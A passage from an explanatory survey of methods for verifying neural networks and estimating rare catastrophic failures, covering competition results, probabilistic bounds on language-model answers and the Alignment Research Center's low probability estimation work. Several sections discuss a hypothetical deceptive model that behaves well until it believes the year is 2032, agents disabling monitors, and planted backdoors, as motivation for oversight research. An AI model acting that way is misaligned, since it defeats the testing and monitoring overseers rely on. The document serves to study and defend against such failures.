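Developers can also train the network so that simple bounds become tight. Interval bounds are quick to compute and respond to small changes in the weights, so developers can include them in the training loss.

Suppose the output of the tiny network is ah₁ + bh₂, with a and b both starting at 1, and that x₁ is never smaller than x₂ in the training data. Then h₂ is always zero on that data, so ordinary training does not change b. The interval bound is a + b, or 2. If the penalty includes this bound, training lowers b to zero, while fitting the data keeps a near 1. The bound falls to about 1, which is now the true maximum. The network fits its training data as well as before, but it no longer responds when x₂ is larger than x₁. If users needed that response, tightening the bound would have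 made the network less accurate.

Kohli and colleagues reported that this kind of training lowered the provable error rate, the highest rate that any permitted attack could cause, below that of earlier methods on two standard sets of images. According to the textbook, when interval bounds work poorly for a network, there is a nearly equivalent network for which they work well, but constructing it probably takes exponentially many units.

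*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent results. The table covers four networks trained with interval bounds to sort small photographs into ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network provably labels correctly under every permitted change.

| Largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
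|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps in 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps in 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps in 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Robustness to larger changes came with much lower ordinary accuracy. Because the verifier left some cases unsettled, it is unclear whether the standard or the wide network is more robust to changes of up to 2 steps. The standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of pictures, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%. Across these four networks and two others, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

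### What verifiers can prove today

In the competition itself, 13 programs tried to prove or refute properties of networks within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. Some of its results were:

| Property | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
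|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| A sentence classifier gives the right label throughout a region | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| A collision-avoidance system gives aircraft suitable advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A photo classifier with 100 categories resists small changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A traffic-sign classifier resists small changes | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

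The aircraft networks are a good measure of progress. When researchers first posed the 186 problems about these networks, some took days and others never finished. Three programs have now settled all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. The winner also settled all 32 problems about an artificial type of network with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks had only two inputs and many of their weights were zero. One set of problems used image classifiers built as transformers, the same basic design as chatbots. These classifiers had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify. The largest network of any kind had 138 million parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as a chatbot with seven billion.

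The sentence classifiers come closest to the problem of overseeing a chatbot. They detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or asking for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers then drew a box around the numbers for many rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. It found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes, even though the classifiers had been adversarially trained on such boxes. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

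Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary searches. Another did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with limited precision.

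The competition does not yet require programs to supply proofs that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues consider this a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for programs like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with Anthropic's AI models. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, but if it supplied proofs that a simpler program could check, users would not have to trust its code.

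### Bounds on a language model's answers

Verifying a chatbot also requires accounting for chance, because the same prompt can lead to many answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one given prompt is acceptable. The paper applies its method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each far larger than any network in the competition.

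Their program builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable branch it has not yet expanded or checked. If the answer is incomplete, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. If the answer is complete, a checker decides whether it is acceptable. The total probability of the answers that pass is a lower bound on the chance that the model gives an acceptable answer, and 1 minus the total for those that fail is an upper bound.

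Suppose answers with a total probability of 0.70 have passed, answers with a total of 0.05 have failed, and the remaining 0.25 is unsettled. The chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.70 and 0.95. If the developers require at least 0.90, they cannot yet tell whether the prompt meets that threshold. If further search raises the failures to 0.12, the upper bound falls to 0.88, and the program certifies the prompt as risky.

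With the same computing budget, this approach certified that prompts were risky in up to 7.6 times as many cases as a method based on random samples. The checkers tested for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled prompts from a collection of hostile contexts. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model and task.

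Certifying the prompt in the example as safe is harder than certifying it as risky, because the program has to confirm acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.90, rather than find failures with a total above 0.10. To prove a failure rate below one in a billion, it would have to check answers that account for all but a billionth of the probability. This may be feasible for a one-word answer. But if a model chooses between two equally likely words at each of 100 steps, covering even half the probability means checking about 6 × 10²⁹ answers. Each guarantee also covers only one prompt.

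Wadhwa and colleagues note that a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Guarantees about rare failures remain unusual, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most work on certifying transformers concerns robustness to attack instead.

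### Writing down "not catastrophic"

Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a formal property to prove. For photographs, the property is simply that the label must not change. For an agent that manages files, a developer might try the rule "never send a command that deletes the production database." An agent that satisfies this rule could still overwrite every record with zeros, or encrypt the database and discard the key. A rule against changing the database at all would prevent these disasters but also most useful work.

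Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees concern whatever their chosen checker accepts. If the checker is another language model, the certificate bounds how often that model approves an answer, and the model may approve some harmful answers.

Christiano identified both obstacles in 2018. He thought the size of networks might be manageable if developers trained models to be verifiable and certified only an easy property that the models satisfied by a wide margin. The lack of a specification seemed to him more like a fatal flaw. He suggested three responses but thought none was satisfactory alone.

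His first idea was to use a model of the overseer as the specification. A proof can't refer to a person, so the specification uses a program J that predicts the person's verdicts. If M is the AI system, the property to prove is that J accepts M(x) for every input x. J is needed only for the proof, so it can be far too slow to use in deployment. For example, J might take an hour to review a command that the agent produces in a second. Verification would then show that every command the agent produces would pass J's review, so the agent would be as reliable as J.

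This moves the difficulty from the agent to J. If J accepts a catastrophic command, an agent that issues it may still be certified. If J wrongly rejects everything a good agent might do on even one input, no proof exists for that agent. So J must also be right in the worst case, which is unlikely if J is a learned model of a person.

Christiano's second response was to build up trust through amplification, in which many calls to a weaker model form a stronger overseer. If developers trust a model of the first overseer, they can combine many copies of it into a specification for a more capable model. Once they have verified that model, they can combine copies of it into the next specification, and so on. Developers have to trust only the first model without a proof. Christiano thought this might be possible if that model answered only a narrow range of questions or was fairly weak, or if developers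 replaced the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. But the later proofs depend on that trust being justified, and on the assumption that many acceptable answers combine into a sound judgement.

### A wider attack and a shorter proof

The third response relies on a mathematical relationship, called duality, between finding an attack and proving that none exists. It does not use a written specification.

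In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary looks for one input on which the system fails. One could prove that no such input exists by checking that the system behaves well on every input, but there are far too many inputs to check, which is also why the adversary's search is hard.

Christiano pointed out that verification makes it easier both to find the best attack and to prove that no attack does better, because it allows more attacks. In the tiny network, an ordinary adversary can choose only x₁ and x₂. Interval bound propagation in effect lets the adversary choose h₁ and h₂ separately, anywhere between 0 and 1. The best attack is then obviously to set both to 1, which gives an output of 2. Proving that no attack does better takes one line, since two numbers that are each at most 1 cannot add up to more than 2. The permitted attacks still include every real input, so the limit applies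 to real inputs as well.

The wider set also includes attacks that no real input could carry out. If the output must never exceed 1.5, setting both hidden units to 1 violates the requirement, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. Linear bounds allow fewer of these attacks. They require h₁ to be at most (z + 1)/2 and h₂ to be at most (1 − z)/2, so the strongest attack gives an output of exactly 1. The proof is still short because it only adds these two inequalities. The aim is to allow enough extra attacks to make the proof short, but not so many that the proof fails for a safe system.

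Christiano suggested applying this idea to catastrophes. Developers would start with a checker that can recognize a catastrophe in ordinary behaviour, extend it to judge the wider set of attacks, and then train an adversary against it. This wider set includes the pseudo-inputs of relaxed adversarial training. Nobody would have to define a catastrophe formally, but an adversary's failure to find one would no longer be a proof in the usual sense. Christiano expected this failure to have a "subtle statistical interpretation", which he left open.

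Extending the checker to internal states that no request could produce may be the hardest part. An overseer can judge what a file agent did with a real request, but it's much less clear what to conclude about these states, because there is no real situation in which to judge whether the agent's action would do harm.

### Whether verification needs too many queries

Shah agreed with Christiano that the lack of a specification looked fatal to verification unless developers combined it with other methods. He accepted that verification might in theory pass guarantees from one model to another, but he expected this to take a lot of resources. Most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas each verdict from a strong overseer takes a lot of work.

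Christiano replied that if the specification is somewhat slower than the model, verification should need only somewhat more compute. Shah then restated his objection in terms of queries, meaning calls to the model or the specification. He suspected that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex. If training takes a billion queries and verification takes a thousand times as many, verification needs too much compute to be practical even when each query needs little. Shah thought this concern was weaker if the training data already covered everything the environment could do, but mostly because training would then need much more compute too.

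Christiano answered that the ratio depends on what developers want to prove. He calls a property easy if, for example, a model with random weights has it, or if every model is close to one that has it. A file agent with random weights produces gibberish, so it is very unlikely to produce a competent plan to disable its monitor. Learning to manage files, by contrast, may use almost all of the model's capacity. Verifying the easy property might then add little to the resources needed to train the hard behaviour. Shah agreed that his own argument was not a clear obstacle in every case.

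The image experiments do not settle this disagreement, because resistance to pixel changes is hard to achieve and hard to prove. Networks trained for it lost much of their accuracy, and thousands of proof attempts still ran out of time. Christiano's hope concerns properties such as never sabotaging an overseer. To test that hope, researchers would first have to state such a property in a form that a verifier can use.

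### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general approach to AI safety based on this kind of proof. It notes that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards, and argues that AI failures may soon be at least as dangerous as infrastructure failures. Under the proposal, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the safety of any system above some threshold of risk or capability. The paper also argues that systems with such guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems without them.

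The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the world model might consist of equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification might require that the pressure never exceed a set limit. The verifier would have to prove that the system keeps the pressure within that limit from every permitted starting state.

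The world model lets specifications describe physical effects rather than a network's outputs, but it also adds another possible source of error to the proof. If the equations omit the possibility that a valve sticks, the controller could be proven safe and still destroy the plant. Shah's objection to verification also applies here. A pressure limit is easy to write down, but for an agent that negotiates contracts or conducts research, the specification would have to cover harms that nobody has listed, and the world model would have to predict how people respond.

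Verifiers can already handle small problems with this structure. In one set from the 2026 competition, each problem combined a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety condition. The task was to determine whether the system would stay safe starting from any state in a bounded region. The winner solved all 12 problems, proving six systems safe and finding counterexamples for the other six, but each system had at most six dimensions and each network at most about 4,000 parameters. The drone problems had the same weakness as the chemical plant. Their world model was a small neural network that approximated the drone's motion, so the 68 proofs apply to that approximation and only indirectly to a real drone.

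## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate how likely a model is to fail without finding any input that causes a failure. Researchers call this low probability estimation. It is meant as a middle ground between proof, which can rule out every failure but only for a property someone has written down, and search, which needs no such definition but finds only failures someone can construct.

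Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C the catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

P_(x∼D) [ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

which is how often the detector would fire on inputs from D. If the estimate responds smoothly to small changes in the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower it, just as they lower any other penalty. In the scheme that ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes, an adversary adjusts D to raise the probability while training adjusts M to lower it. This is Christiano's game again, except that the adversary supplies a distribution instead of a particular input. ARC regards it as a form of relaxed adversarial training.

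### What sampling can measure

As the earlier example of a hundred million clean tests showed, random testing can only put an upper limit on the rate of failures it never finds. After n tests without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is the rate p at which such a result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Lowering this limit tenfold therefore takes ten times as many tests. As Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a count of zero also cannot distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Training cannot use the count as a signal either, because small changes to the weights will usually leave it at zero.

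ARC uses an example to show how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only if three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling for failures directly would take about a billion billion inputs to find one. Measuring the conditions separately would take about a million inputs for each, or three million in total. The estimate would be rough, since each condition would appear only about once in its sample, but even a hundred times as many inputs would be a tiny fraction of what direct sampling needs.

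Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one unusual feature of an input caused all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore has to examine how the network produces each condition.

The probability of failure is sometimes easy to estimate even though nobody could find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible. But the hash behaves like a random string, so the probability of any particular output is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

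### Why a rough estimate might be enough

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves well until the answer is yes. Testers could change the dates on some news articles, but the model would probably detect other details that didn't fit, such as the name of the president.

The testers don't know who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in the name at random, along with every other detail they are unsure about. Nearly all the resulting articles would look fake, but if the testers randomize enough details, the distribution should include a few convincing ones, even if nobody can pick them out. An estimator might identify three neurons that each respond to one detail, where the model misbehaves if all three are active. It could then estimate how often all three are active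 without knowing which articles would activate them.

ARC argues more broadly that even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake one for real use and cause a catastrophe on purpose, whereas a benign model would cause one only by accident. The estimate can therefore be quite inaccurate and still tell the two apart. Suppose the deceptive model causes a catastrophe once in 10¹² inputs and the benign one once in 10²⁴. If the estimate is a thousand times too low for the deceptive model and a thousand times too high for the benign one, the deceptive model's estimated risk is still a million times higher.

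This tolerance covers errors in the size of a risk that the estimator accounts for. If the estimator doesn't account for the part of the network that checks the year, it may give both models the same tiny probability of failure.

### Following a distribution through the network

To show how an estimator could work without failing inputs, ARC treats the model and the detector as one large network. Normally a network turns one input into one set of activations at each layer. ARC's estimator instead keeps an approximate description of the whole distribution of activations. The simplest version uses Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, which need only a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair:

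1. Choose a Gaussian distribution for the inputs.
2. Calculate the means and covariances of the activations after the next layer.
3. Replace the true distribution of those activations with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the detector's output, and read off the probability that it fires.

The approximation in step 3 can be poor for rare events. Suppose an input x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a layer computes ReLU(x), and the detector fires if the result is above 3. This happens whenever x is above 3, which has probability 0.135%. ReLU(x) has mean about 0.40 and standard deviation about 0.58. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 only about four times in a million, so the estimate is more than 300 times too low. The Gaussian matches the typical values reasonably well but not the extreme ones.

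ARC also considered describing each layer as a sum of independent features, much like those that sparse autoencoders find, but the same difficulty arises. A feature that represents lethality might be very informative about catastrophes and almost useless for describing ordinary activations, so a method that fits ordinary activations would probably leave it out. ARC called choosing a better measure of fit one of the main open questions.

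A worse problem is that the estimator forgets how the network calculated each value. ARC illustrates this with a complicated function h that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in no pattern the estimator can follow. The network has two layers:

- The first layer takes x and passes on both x and h(x).
- The second layer calculates h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two results agree.

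The two calculations of h(x) always agree, so the network outputs 1 with probability 1. But the estimator has to treat the first as a coin toss unrelated to x, and it treats the second layer's calculation as another, independent toss. Two such tosses agree half the time, so it estimates the probability as 0.5. If the network instead raised an alarm when the results differed, the estimator would predict an alarm on half of all inputs, although none could occur.

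ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that both layers do the same calculation. To do so, it would have to model all the layers together, which creates another difficulty. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no input can produce, the estimator will again predict failures of checks that never fail. If it includes only combinations that some input produces, the estimator can give a positive probability of catastrophe only if a catastrophic input exists.

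That second restriction is too strict. Suppose a network has N possible inputs and is equally likely to fail on exactly one of them or on none, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N), halfway between 0 and 1/N. An estimator that must never include an impossible combination would usually have to output zero. ARC concluded that estimates may have to come from summary statistics, such as means and correlations, without a complete distribution that produces them.

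### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event that a computer can check, such as the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or word fragment) being "tree". The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently. They used eight kinds of input, including English words, Spanish words, pieces of Python code, and capital letters after the words "He screamed".

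To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 for each model and kind of input. They limited each estimator to roughly 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have found the target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, the correction is

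P_(x∼p) [failure] = E_(x∼q) [ (p(x)/q(x)) · F(x) ]

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million under p, and q makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely. A thousand samples from q then contain about a hundred failures. Each counts for only 1/100,000, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. If q concentrates on only a few of the failing inputs, the estimate becomes unreliable, because the occasional failure of another kind gets a huge weight.

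The simpler method treats each position separately, making a fragment more likely there if it tends to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one fragment, favoring replacements that raise the score. Wu and Hilton adapted this from a program that searches for jailbreaks.

They also tried two methods, called activation extrapolation, that don't need to find the target. Both run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its final activations or scores, and use that to estimate the probability of the rare event. The simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

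The more elaborate version splits each final set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It assumes that the parts are independent and combines every a with every b. This turns 65,000 runs into about four billion artificial combinations, and sorting makes it possible to count those that produce the target without checking each one. If both parts contribute equally to a target with a probability of one in a hundred million, the method needs about 10,000 runs instead of a hundred million. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over sampling.

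Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q̂ of a true probability p with the penalty p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1. A perfect estimate gets 0, one that is ten times too high gets 1.4, and one that is ten times too low gets 6.7. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's raw estimates with a fitted curve. The average penalties were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
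| Gaussian fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was clearly the most accurate method, although its best average penalty on the four-layer model was slightly higher than the penalty for an estimate ten times too high. The random walk did relatively better in larger models, probably because the effect of one fragment depends more on the others in those models. Recombining activations beat plain sampling, but lost much of its advantage as the models grew. Many more runs did not make it as accurate as importance sampling, so its main limitation was the assumption that the two parts are independent.

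The result is awkward for ARC, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it means finding failures and training on them. Activation extrapolation could provide a new kind of training, but so far its estimates are worse. An audience member asked Hilton whether recombining activations really involved looking inside the model. Hilton acknowledged that the method used only the last layer and said he hoped later methods would make more use of the others.

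The task was also much easier to define than a catastrophe. A developer worried about one word could block it, but a dangerous plan may take thousands of words and many actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that the formal setting is less restrictive than it looks, because another language model could act as the detector, for example by checking whether a program contains bugs. That model's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

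### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues took a more immediately practical approach. They measured how close each test query came to producing a harmful answer, then used the riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. This method requires neither a failure during testing nor an explanation of how the network works.

Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, researchers can calculate that a query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful answer without sampling a million answers. Let Q(n) be the harmful-answer probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), so that this relationship becomes a straight line against log n. They then fitted the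 line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to larger n.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as queries become ten times rarer. If the trend continues, the next two exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8, so the worst of 10,000 queries would have about a 0.2% chance of producing the answer, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1.7% chance.

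Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. For two Claude models and their base models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten riskiest queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make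 a model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also relies on only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change the forecast considerably, and even the riskiest test queries may not show how the most extreme ones behave. These assumptions are plausible for many ordinary failures, where a slightly better-worded request carries a slightly higher risk, but they fit Hilton's imagined model poorly. That model behaves perfectly until it believes the year is 2032, so its risk on today's queries need not rise gradually towards the failure, and there may be no trend to extend.

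### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, that estimators which use a network's internals should compete with random sampling. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ that already includes the detector, and suppose we want to estimate its average output over random inputs x. Averaging 1/ε² samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. For example, with 10,000 samples, ε = 0.01 and the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

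ARC conjectures that an estimator can always do at least this well in about the same time, if it gets a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the time sampling takes, up to a constant factor.
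- E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ], which means that its average squared error is no larger than sampling's.
- G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

The extra input c is a random context, which stops π from simply containing the answer. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, each with its own average output, and π is far too short to list them all. A useful explanation therefore has to describe how the network works.

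ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of what the term excludes. Suppose an estimator has only a crude argument that a network's average output is 0. It runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument that the other inputs behave like those 100. Ruling out extrapolation from samples forces the estimator to find reasons for the network's behavior, and those reasons can reveal how a failure would happen before anyone has seen one.

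ARC uses an example to explain why such an estimator should keep up with sampling. A crude calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 inputs. The gap is too large to be an accident across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something in the circuit must explain it. Two parts of the circuit might use the same input bit, in which case π can record the connection and G can take it into account.

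Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits and be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then records which bits matter, and G checks the combinations. If G has time to check only 512, it does only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that an estimator can match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

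An explanation is useful only if developers can find it. In a more practical version of the principle, a second program monitors training and builds π alongside the network, in a comparable amount of time. This might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. People would not have to understand π, which could be as large and obscure as the network.

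### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC began with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs. It uses simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The main test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each and about 328,000 weights in total.

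Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the layer-by-layer Gaussian approach. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. In the earlier ReLU example, the third-order cumulant would measure how much further the values stretch above the mean than below it.

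The estimator calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order. Higher orders make the estimate more accurate, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 16.8 million third-order ones. Wu and colleagues reduced the computation by storing the large tables of cumulants in compressed form.

This works well on wide random networks because each unit adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, which makes the activations approximately Gaussian. To reach an error of ε on a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε is small enough.

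In experiments with ReLU networks, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It did especially well on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. If N is a million, such an event happens once in a hundred million inputs. A million samples would have about a 1% chance of including it, while the method's estimate would fall between 0.7 and 1.3 in a hundred million.

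This is the clearest evidence so far that an estimator can measure an event too rare to find. However, the networks were very simple, and the method works less well on deeper ones. It also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked no better than ordinary training, but it showed that an estimate made without samples can guide training. ARC hopes such training could eventually make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training data.

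### Trained networks

ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make a few particular high-order cumulants very important, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. The method would need some additional explanation of which high-order cumulants matter.

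ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult even tiny trained networks can be. It is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent most of its effort on models that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full explanation, with an estimate much cheaper than sampling |
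| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no estimate that matches sampling |

ARC worked out from the weights that the smallest of these models in effect compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In some regions the two multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. A short geometric calculation gives an error rate of one in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

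The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden units. ARC identified what some of them do, such as tracking the largest number so far, and used the same idea to hand-design a larger model that is 99% accurate. But most of the other units have too many connections to separate in this way, and the errors in ARC's approximations add up. ARC has offered the model as a public challenge, and says an estimate that matched sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

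A chatbot with seven billion parameters is about 16 million times as large. Size alone doesn't rule out the approach, because ARC wants an algorithm to find the explanations instead of researchers working them out by hand. But it doesn't yet have such an algorithm for trained networks of even a few hundred parameters, so estimating a chatbot's chance of catastrophe is still a very distant prospect.

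### Whether accurate estimates are possible at all

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests that no method can give accurate estimates for every network. ARC illustrates this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a formula such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

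Each bracket, called a clause, requires at least one of its three parts to be true. 20 of the 32 possible assignments satisfy this formula, so a random assignment does so with probability 62.5%. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always tell whether a large formula has a satisfying assignment, and that even approximating the number of solutions is hard. A model could behave catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies such a formula. Accurately estimating the model's chance of catastrophe would then be just as hard.

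ARC accepts this but argues that a reasonable estimate may still be possible. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or 67%, for the formula above, which is close to the true value. For 100 clauses, the same calculation gives about 1.6 in a million.

Some structure is easy to take into account. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of the 100 clauses, always without "not". Setting it to true satisfies all 20. If the clauses are otherwise independent, the probability is about seven times the simple estimate.

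For a formula chosen at random, the simple calculation gives the exact average over all such formulas, so it is a sensible estimate even though it may be wrong for that formula. It could be badly wrong for a formula that someone chose because it has many solutions. Trained networks present the same problem, because training selects their weights for the behavior they produce. ARC replies that the training process must contain the information about how it selected the weights. An estimator that starts with the randomly initialized network and follows every update might be able to use that information without solving 3-SAT in general.

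This is a good answer to the claim that hard cases make the project hopeless, because ARC needs to estimate only what a real training process produces. But it doesn't provide the estimator, and the random-network result doesn't show that one exists. It also helps less with a finished network from an unknown source. Hilton acknowledged that an estimator may not be able to detect a planted backdoor efficiently unless something in its explanation identifies the backdoor.

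### Inputs that the distribution leaves out

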